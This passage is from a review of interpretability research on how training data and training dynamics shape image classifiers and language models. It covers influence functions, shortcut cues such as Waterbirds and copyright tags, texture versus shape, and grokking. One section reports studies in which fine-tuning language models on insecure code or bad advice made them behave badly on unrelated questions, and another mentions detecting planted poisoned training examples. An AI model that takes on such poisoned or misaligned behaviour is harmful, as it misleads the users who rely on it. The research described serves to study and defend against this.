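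They instead predict how the whole distribution of outputs changes. They take a set of trained networks, shift each one's weights by its estimated response to the deletion, and compare the outputs before and after. This can detect effects that don't show up in the average. In an artificial curve-fitting task, removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. On MNIST, they picked out images whose removal should make an output less variable without changing its average much, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

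Unrolling also gives influence functions a better justification. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles into a local minimum, even one of several, unrolling converges to the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on concrete strength data, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training.

This is a good response to failures on single deletions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Park and colleagues removed half the data at a time and averaged five networks for each subset, which reduces the noise considerably, and influence functions still did much worse than TRAK. The new experiments also use small networks, and the proof assumes that training has run for long enough, so it may not cover a large network whose training stops early.

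### Examples that teach the same thing

Most of these methods score each example separately and add up the scores, so a list of the ten most influential images may contain ten near-copies. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, instead score a whole set of examples by how much removing it would increase the prediction's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant for the bell-shaped distributions they use.

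Calculating this for every possible set is impractical, so they approximate it by how much the set would reduce uncertainty on its own. Suppose the variance is 1 with no data, 1/2 after one photograph and 1/3 after an identical second one. The first photograph reduces the entropy by ½·ln 2 ≈ 0.35, and the copy by only another 0.20. A search that adds one example at a time will therefore select a different photograph over the copy if it reduces the entropy by more than 0.20.

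To get these variances, Tailor and colleagues describe each example by its gradient, much as TRAK does, and use a statistical model in which the variance depends only on the inputs. They report competitive results on three tests, including one that involved finding training examples an attacker had planted. But the score ignores labels, so a picture of a cat would get the same score whether it was labeled "cat" or "dog". The score for a single example also has no sign, so it can't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

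### From outputs to internal concepts

Influence functions can be applied to an internal decision as well as to a network's output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a direction in one layer, such as one that a linear probe has found for a concept, or an entry of a sparse autoencoder. It then replaces the gradient of the test loss in the influence function with the gradient of the activity along that direction. The result estimates how much each training example strengthens or weakens the concept on a given input.

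They tested this on language models after further training on small datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or objectionable opinions. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones, trained again, and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing examples by Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets.

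The method took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, about the same as an ordinary influence function. Another method uses no gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the direction. It took 57 seconds and was often about as good as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues note that an example may score highly on this measure because it resembles what the model already writes, in which case training on it changes little.

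The retraining shows that the selected examples affect the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they created the internal concept, because the researchers choose the concept's direction beforehand and the formula keeps it fixed. A model trained without those examples might represent the same concept along another direction.

### What a score leaves out

An attribution score links a training example to an output but doesn't show which part of the example mattered. Suppose deleting a photograph of a husky in snow from the training data makes a network less confident about another husky in snow. The network may have learned about fur from the deleted photograph, or it may have learned to rely on snow, a misleading cue, and the score would be the same. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses influential examples to look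 for such cues in text classifiers, but a person still has to work out what the examples have in common.

Koh and Liang's second formula estimates the effect of altering a training example rather than deleting it. They trained a simple model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. According to the second formula, much of that influence came from the entry marking them as children. This result was easy to interpret because each input had a name. For a photograph, the same formula would give a value for each pixel, and someone would still have to decide whether the important pixels showed fur or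 snow.

A score also doesn't show which units or circuits carry the effect. Koh and Liang compared their dog-and-fish network with a simpler classifier on a picture of a clownfish that both classified correctly. The helpful training images for the simpler classifier were mostly fish with similar pixels, while some of the most helpful images for the network were dogs. The scores are good evidence that the two systems had learned to recognise the fish in different ways, but they don't explain how a picture of a dog helped. To explain that, researchers would have to find the features that the dog picture changed and test whether the network uses them to recognise the fish.

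## How does the make-up of the training data select the cues a network uses?

If nearly every husky in the training set stands in snow, a network can lower its training loss by using either the dog or the snow as a cue, and the labels don't indicate which to use. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut. Whether a network relies on a shortcut depends on how often the cues point to different labels in the training data and how easily the network can extract each one.

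### The horse and the copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Its makers collected the pictures automatically from Flickr. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag near the lower left corner. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), organisers and contestants overlooked the tags for many years.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on this benchmark. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. Their test scores for horses were almost the same, with an average precision of 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 per cent for the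 deep network.

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which pixels mattered. This method divides the final score among the inputs to the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs to the layer before, and so on until every pixel has a share. In tagged pictures, the older classifier's score came mostly from the tag, while the network's came from the horse and rider. When the researchers erased the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made the older classifier output "horse".

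This is often called Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions.

The most famous shortcut in image classification was therefore not a deep network's, but the deep network had one too. It needed square inputs, so the software padded non-square pictures by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence for the class. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Other deep networks may also use the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a VGG16 on the same benchmark and found high relevance on the tag, though a relevance map is weaker evidence than erasing the tag and checking the output.

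### Waterbirds

The copyright tags were an accident, so nobody controlled how often they appeared. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset with a known shortcut for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in the training set 95 per cent of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

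| Group | Training pictures | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of these pictures and wrong on every picture in the two smallest groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

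Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and it classified every training picture correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent, in a task where guessing gives 50. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies the worst group as waterbirds on land. The average stayed high because it weights each group by its share of the training set, so a 40 per cent error rate on waterbirds on land lowers it by less than half a point.

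The same thing happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8 per cent, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1 per cent.

The network had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land, probably by memorising them, without learning a rule that worked reliably for new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights so heavily that the network could no longer fit every picture, its worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7 per cent in training and 21.3 per cent on the test set.

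In the extreme case, the labels are random and no cue predicts them in general. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that standard networks can still fit the training pictures. A network has to memorise individual pictures to do this, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. On Waterbirds, a network can use the background for most pictures and memorise the exceptions.

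### How two cues compete

A linear classifier shows how the wrong cue can win. Let the score be

s = w1·bird + w2·background

where a positive score means "waterbird". The bird cue is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background cue is 2 for water and −2 for land, because we assume that it gives a stronger signal. Both weights start at zero.

If the background always matches the bird, every training example changes w2 twice as much as w1, so w2 stays equal to 2·w1. A waterbird on land then gets a score of w1 − 2·w2 = −3·w1, which is negative and therefore wrong. The classifier has a useful weight on the bird, but the background contributes more to the score.

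If 5 per cent of the examples are exceptions, the first update still favours the background by a factor of 1.8. The exceptions then have the largest errors, and they push w1 up and w2 down until the classifier gets them right. A deep network can memorise the exceptions instead, and their errors then no longer reduce its reliance on the background.

Real networks behave somewhat like this sum. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that the logits for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of the logits for its background alone and for its bird alone. The paper also varies how often the background matches the bird in training, and tests each network on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

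| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained with a perfect correlation failed on most pictures in its worst group, yet it recognised birds almost as well as the other networks once the background was removed. It had learned the right cue but didn't rely on it when the background conflicted with it. The last row shows that a lower score doesn't always mean a network has learned the shortcut. That network never saw a background in training, so it can't have learned the shortcut, but it still lost 20 points on ordinary pictures, presumably because the unfamiliar backgrounds interfered.

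These networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned to recognize birds from it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on "dominoes", pictures with an easy cue in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which always matched the label, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

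When the top half also matched the label every time, the networks relied only on that half, and worst-group accuracy was zero. When it matched 99 or 95 per cent of the time, they learned the harder cue well. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the last convolutional layer, using data in which the two halves were independent. Even when the network had been trained with a perfect correlation, the probe could identify the digits and clothes with high accuracy, but it did much less well with cars and trucks. How much of the harder cue a network still represents therefore depends on how much harder that cue is.

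A probe can also succeed on an untrained network, especially with handwritten digits, but Kirichenko and colleagues report a further comparison showing that training had contributed to the representation. They contrast their results with those of Hermann and Lampinen (2020), who found that networks sometimes failed to represent a predictive cue at all. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) continues that work with pictures that combine ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes.

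### Texture or shape?

Researchers have long disputed whether networks classify ordinary photographs by shape or by texture. A photographed cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which cue the network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues separated the two cues with software that redraws one picture in the style of another. One of their pictures has the outline of a boat and the surface of a chair. They counted the answer "boat" as a decision by shape and "chair" as a decision by texture. People mostly answered by shape, while convolutional networks mostly answered by texture.

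Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data. They redrew the ImageNet pictures in other styles, which left the outlines but made the original textures useless as a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues give these figures for ResNet-50, where shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the outline:

| Training pictures | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
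| Stylised ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 20.5% | 76.8% |

Training the network on pictures in which texture was not a reliable cue made it classify by shape. Further training on ordinary pictures reversed this change, although the resulting network was slightly more accurate than the original.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict test was unfair. The textures included colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

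Their own test weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A filter smooths away texture while keeping most edges, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 pictures into 16 categories. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

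| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost by far the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and longer schedules, cut that loss by almost half without changing the architecture. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, came closest to the human results.

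### Why the two tests disagree

Conflict tests and suppression tests measure different things, so their results can differ and both be correct. In the linear example with a perfect correlation, the background determines the class whenever the two cues conflict, so a conflict test would show a strong background bias. But if we blank out the background, the bird alone still gives the right class, so a suppression test would show no reliance on the background. Similarly, a network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify well without texture when shape is available.

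The pictures also differ in what counts as shape and what counts as texture. If a chair's "texture" includes pieces of chair legs, a network that responds to local shape will seem to prefer texture.

The suppression test's edits aren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5 and 27.6 per cent may therefore come from this imbalance. Burgert and colleagues report similar patterns with other edits, including a blur that removes more texture, but acknowledge that no edit isolates a cue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

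Both groups changed the result by changing the training, which is strong evidence against a fixed texture bias in convolutional networks. It doesn't show that networks would favor other cues over texture in a fair test where they conflict, so the title of the 2025 paper claims more than its experiment tested.

### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression test on five datasets from each of three fields, using ResNet-50 throughout. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that chance accuracy became 0 and accuracy on the original pictures became 1.

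For everyday photographs, shuffling pieces of the image reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing the image or converting it to greyscale had little effect. Medical networks depended more on colour, which helps to identify blood cells and stained tissue, though the results varied between datasets and the chest X-rays had no colour. Networks that classify pictures of the ground from above (remote sensing) depended most on texture and also lost accuracy without colour. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns with no characteristic outline.

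The same holds for classes within one dataset. For 88 per cent of ImageNet's classes, disrupting local shape did more damage than smoothing texture, but corn, zebras and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. These comparisons don't isolate the cause, because the fields differ in many ways, but they fit the idea that a network relies on whatever distinguishes its classes.

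### Finding cues nobody thought to test

All these experiments start from a suspected cue. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, look for unsuspected ones by comparing two ways of training on the same pictures. They use datamodels, which estimate how much each training picture affects a given prediction (see the previous section). The method works like this:

1. For each test picture, compute a list of training-picture weights under each way of training, and scale both lists to length 1.
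2. Subtract from the first list the part that points in the same direction as the second. If the lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.8), so the second training picture matters only under the first way of training.
3. Find the directions in which these remainders vary most across the test set, and collect the test pictures that match each direction best.
4. Look at those pictures, guess what they have in common, add that feature to other pictures and compare the effect on the two sets of networks.

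Shah and colleagues first compared networks trained with and without data augmentation, which here meant randomly cropping and mirroring the training pictures. On a task with 17 groups of animals, augmentation raised accuracy from 81 to 89 per cent, but it also strengthened some shortcuts. Adding yellow polka dots to a picture raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 percentage points with augmentation and 2 without. Overlaying a spider's web raised the probability of "spider" by more than 10 points with augmentation and 1 without. Cropping may explain the web's effect, since a crop can cut out the spider but keep the web and the label, but they didn't test this.

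Pretraining on other data can also remove one shortcut and add another. On Waterbirds, a yellow patch raised the probability of "landbird" by 12 points in networks trained from scratch but lowered it slightly in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Human faces in the background had almost no effect on the networks trained from scratch but raised the probability of "landbird" by up to 4 points in the pretrained ones.

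The cues a network uses depend on its training settings as well as its data. Shah and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the learning rate and batch size. Adding a small pattern of rectangles to images raised the predicted probability of "truck" by 7 percentage points in networks trained with a low learning rate and large batches, and by 2 points in those trained with a high learning rate and small batches.

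### Correcting the balance

The simplest remedy for a known shortcut is to train on equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds this means keeping 56 pictures from each, or 224 out of 4,795. This discards most of the data, but it works surprisingly well.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps all the pictures and changes the loss. Instead of the average over all examples, it minimises

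max over groups g of (average loss on g)

so training concentrates on whichever group is currently worst. This barely helps if the network can memorise everything, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got the same worst-group accuracy with group DRO as without it, 41.1 per cent. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7 per cent, compared with 37.8 for ordinary training with a strong penalty.

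*Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one network to find difficult examples, then gives those examples more weight when training a second. It needs no group labels for the training set.

Kirichenko and colleagues train the network in the ordinary way, then replace only its last layer, fitting the new one to a small, separate set of pictures with groups of equal size. In the linear example, this amounts to choosing w1 and w2 again without changing how the network measures the bird or the background. The table gives their comparison, in per cent.

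| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Equal groups | 89.1 | not given | 85.6 | not given |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| New last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Small differences between the remedies mean little, because the two papers' figures for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ by 15 points (60.0 and 74.9). The gain over ordinary training is much larger than the differences among the better remedies. Every remedy with a reported average accuracy lowers it, because the shortcut helps on most pictures.

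The success of the new last layer supports the finding from the grey backgrounds that much of the failure came from how the network weighted its features, rather than from missing features. But retraining the last layer on stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias only from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

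Larger networks can also help. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a method that, without using group labels, reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with ResNet-50 and 93.6 per cent with a much larger vision transformer.

Balancing the known groups doesn't protect against changes within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and most existing remedies lost notable worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, which prepares for such changes during training, was more robust to them.

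Someone also has to know about the shortcut. The groups needn't be exact. When Sagawa and colleagues grouped the CelebA faces by lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead of by gender, group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent. But Kirichenko and colleagues note that even methods that train without group labels almost always use some to choose their settings. Nobody could have supplied such labels for the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC until someone noticed the copyright tags.

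## How do the decisions change as training goes on?

Training pictures usually contain both easy and hard cues, such as the snow behind a husky and the shape of its muzzle, but a network learns them at different times. Researchers track this by testing checkpoints from different stages of training. Some of the largest changes happen in the first few epochs, and others happen long after the network has fitted its training labels, when the training loss hardly changes.

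### The first epochs

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* followed ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. This network has four groups of layers after an opening convolution. Average selectivity, the degree to which units respond to one class above all others, rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch. It dropped within three to five epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

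The paper then removed units from checkpoints, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the damage. In two of the first three groups, removing the most selective units first clearly did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, while random removal did about the same damage throughout. But even in early epochs, random removal did more damage than removing the most selective units first.

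A training experiment gives stronger evidence that selective units matter early. Penalising selectivity from the first epoch made the network significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty at epoch 5 hardly changed its accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos had penalised selectivity throughout training and lost little or no accuracy, but they used smaller networks and smaller pictures, so the importance of this early period may depend on how difficult the task is. It is also unknown why the early penalty reduces accuracy. Selective units may help the other units learn, or the penalty may disturb early training in some other way.

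These units may appear because the network is almost linear at first. The paper measured how similarly early and late layers arrange the same pictures, using a score called centred kernel alignment. The similarity was high in the first few epochs and then became low. While it is high, later layers add little to what the early layers compute, so a class-selective unit in an early layer can influence the output almost directly. This is indirect evidence, because two layers can arrange pictures in similar ways even if the steps between them aren't linear.

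### Averages before shapes

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which properties of the pictures a network uses at each stage of training. The simplest is the mean, the average value of each pixel in a class. The covariance is the next simplest and describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics describe relations among three or more pixels, and a network needs them to recognise most shapes.

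They worked out the order for a single unit that separates two classes. Near the start, its output hardly depends on the input, so the average update to each weight depends only on the difference between the class means, m:

w ∝ m

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Once the weights have grown, products of pairs of inputs also affect the updates, and the weights turn towards

w ∝ C⁻¹·m

where C is the covariance within the classes. Suppose the class means differ by 2 on one input and by 1 on another, the two inputs vary independently, and their variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. The unit starts by giving the first input twice the weight of the second. It then moves towards weights in the ratio of 2/4 to 1/0.25, or 0.5 to 4, which gives the second input eight times the weight of the first. The second input separates the classes by less but is much more consistent.

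Later still, products of four inputs start to affect the unit's boundary and move it closer to the best possible one. The statistics that determine the boundary become more complex during training, but the unit's function does not, because the boundary is always a straight cut.

To test the idea on a deep network, Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it. Every run started from the same weights, and they always measured accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures.

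| Substitute training set | How the pictures are made | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | random values with the right means and covariances for each class | about 50 |
| WGAN | output of ten image-generating networks, one per class | about 1,000 |
| cifar5m | output of a more realistic image generator, labelled by a trained classifier | about 2,000 |

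A person can't recognise anything in the Gaussian pictures, but for 50 steps they were as useful for training as real photographs. More realistic imitations remained good substitutes for longer. The networks may still have differed in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, such as which pictures they classified correctly. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in other convolutional networks and in vision transformers, including ones already trained on ImageNet.

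### When simple statistics stop being enough

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real pictures and testing the checkpoints on artificial ones. They reasoned that a checkpoint using only means and covariances should change its answer when a picture is given another class's means and covariances, but not when all the picture's other statistics are removed.

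For a single pixel, transferring the statistics of class B to a picture of class A uses the formula

new value = mean of B + (spread of B / spread of A) · (old value − mean of A)

Suppose class A has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and class B has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10. A value of 120 is one standard deviation above the mean of A, so it becomes 160, which is one standard deviation above the mean of B. For whole pictures, the formula uses covariance matrices instead of standard deviations, and it changes the pictures as little as possible on average.

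On CIFAR-10, one of the networks, ConvNeXt, assigned more than 40 per cent of these edited pictures to the new class after 1,024 steps. Guessing would give 10 per cent. With 128 pictures per step, the network was then between two and three epochs into a run of about 168.

Belrose and colleagues deleted the other statistics by generating pictures that matched the means, or the means and covariances, of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked early in training on pictures that matched only the means, and later and higher on pictures that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, early checkpoints classified the mean-only pictures more accurately than real ones.

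Accuracy on the artificial pictures then dropped, often below 10 per cent by the end of training. The loss on these pictures therefore follows a U-shaped curve. It rises late in training because the network has also learned to use relations between many pixels, which are wrong in the artificial pictures, and not necessarily because it has stopped using averages. The U shape barely appeared on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, probably because means and covariances alone are enough to produce realistic pictures for these datasets. Fake digits made this way are clearly recognisable.

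Language models learn in a similar order. The simplest statistics of text are how often each token and each pair of tokens occurs. Belrose and colleagues generated random text that matched these frequencies and tested Pythia on it, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The loss on this text reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the passage it is reading. In the largest model, the loss late in training was lower for tokens further into the passage, as this explanation predicts.

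### Features that become easier to compute

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied the order in which recognisable features appear. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer, about five times as many as the layer has units. They defined a feature's complexity as

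K = 1 − average over layers of I

where I measures how well a linear probe can read the feature from a layer. Suppose I is 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 over four layers. The feature is available almost from the start, and K is 0.05. If the values are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, most of the network is needed to compute the feature, and K is 0.65.

The simple features included sky, sea, lines and watermarks, while the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insects' legs. The copyright tags on the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC resemble watermarks, so they may be among the easiest cues for a network to extract. Skip connections carried the simple features almost unchanged to the end of the network, but the complex ones formed gradually over many layers.

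Complex features also tended to appear later in training. For each feature of the finished network, Fel and colleagues measured at every epoch how well a linear probe could read it from the second-to-last layer. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became readable was close to 0.5, so there were many exceptions. The measurement leaves out features that the network learned early and later lost, because it tracks only those in the finished network.

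Fel and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the logits. In the finished network, simple features contributed most. At the end of the first epoch, important features could be simple or complex. Over the rest of training, the most important 1 per cent of features became simpler, in the sense that a probe could read them from earlier layers. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features sinking towards the input.

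The lack of a pattern after one epoch may be compatible with the finding that networks use simple statistics first, because an epoch on ImageNet takes more than a thousand steps at common batch sizes, and the stage that uses only means and covariances may be over by then. The two studies also define simplicity differently. Fel and colleagues' score depends on the network's own layers, and they concede that it can overestimate complexity early in training because a linear probe can't yet read the features from the layers. Part of the later simplification may therefore be an artefact of the measure. Their results also come from one network, so they don't show how common sedimentation is.

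### Complex interactions fade and return

Zhang's group tracked simplicity differently, by counting how many input parts each interaction involves (an interaction is the part of the output that depends on a particular set of input parts). In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained image, text and 3D-shape classifiers for 512 epochs and measured the interactions at different epochs.

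Before training, interactions among a medium number of parts had the largest total strength. Random noise would produce this pattern, because there are more sets of medium size. Ten parts, for example, form 10 sets of one part, 252 sets of five and one set of ten, so if every set has a random effect of similar strength, the sets of five have the largest total.

Training first reduced the effects of medium and large sets until almost only the effects of small sets remained. After that, larger and larger sets gained influence. The gap between training and test loss was small while the effects of medium and large sets were fading, and it widened soon after those effects began to return.

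The timing matches partly because Zhang and colleagues set the boundary between the two phases at the epoch when the gap began to widen. That choice doesn't guarantee that interactions would be simplest around the same epoch, but in most of their networks they were.

They also tested whether complex interactions carry over to new pictures. For each set size, they compared the average interactions in training and test examples of the same class. The two averages were less similar for larger sets. When they gave 0.17 per cent of the training examples wrong labels, the networks used much larger sets for those examples than for correctly labelled ones. To memorise a mislabelled picture, a network has to separate it from similar pictures with other labels, and it can do this by combining many parts.

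Zhang and colleagues found that test accuracy kept rising after the gap started to widen, so the networks were still learning useful combinations along with useless ones. Ren and colleagues developed a mathematical account of the two phases and report that it predicts the measured changes well. Because outputs grow during training, they divide the strength of each size of interaction by a total, so the share for simple interactions can shrink without the network having lost them.

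### Grokking

In grokking, a network gets better on new data long after it has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers that began to solve unseen problems in modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for the same delay in image classifiers. These classifiers usually do well on test pictures early in training, which leaves little room for a late jump in accuracy. They therefore tested the networks on adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes chosen to cause errors. To make one, they repeatedly changed a test picture in the direction that most increased the loss, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

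A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist these changes after about 10,000 steps. After about 200,000 steps, it classified the altered pictures almost as accurately as ordinary ones. A small fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits also began to improve after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs at 200 digits per step. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness and also found it in a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare.

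### Switching lines move to the boundary

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness by movements of the borders between linear regions, where units switch on or off. To count how many of these borders pass close to a picture, they used a measure called local complexity:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another.
2. From the picture, move a small distance r in each direction and in its opposite, which gives 50 points around it.
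3. Run all 50 points through the network.
4. In each layer, count the units that are on for some of these points and off for others.

For most networks r was 0.005, and they usually averaged the count over 1,024 training pictures, 1,024 test pictures and 1,024 random points.

We can calculate local complexity for the small network from the first section, using two directions, along x1 and x2, and r = 0.2. Around (1, 0.25), both units are on at all four points, so the local complexity is 0. Around (0.6, 0.5), the sum for h1 is 0.3 at two points and −0.1 at the other two, and the same is true of h2. Both units switch, so the local complexity is 2.

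During training, local complexity usually fell a little at first, rose until the network had fitted the training data, and then fell again. This second fall began before the delayed improvement in every case. Humayun and colleagues also computed the exact borders on a flat slice through three training digits. Late in training, most borders had moved away from the digits and gathered along the line where the network's answer changes from one class to another.

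*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) compares one such slice before and after training for about 37 times longer than it took to fit the data. The slice ended up with half as many regions, and the output changed much less steeply around the digits. A small change to a picture then moves the score only a little, which would explain why the network resists such changes.

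Changing the training settings shifted or removed the effect:

| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness came |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Training set from 1,000 to 60,000 digits | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
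| The same increase, but with random labels | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Adding batch normalisation | ResNet18 and a smaller convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | much later or not at all |

A network trained on random labels has to memorise them, which needs sharp changes around individual digits, and its borders stayed near the data for longer. The result for batch size is harder to interpret, because each step with a batch of 512 uses eight times as many pictures as a step with a batch of 64, so fewer steps don't necessarily mean less training.

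The last row is a serious problem for the claim that deep networks "always" grok. Humayun and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments, though it is a standard part of many image classifiers, including the usual ResNets. Batch normalisation places the borders as close to the training data as possible before every step, which hinders them from moving away. When they trained a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on all of ImageNet, local complexity kept rising and the borders showed no sign of migrating.

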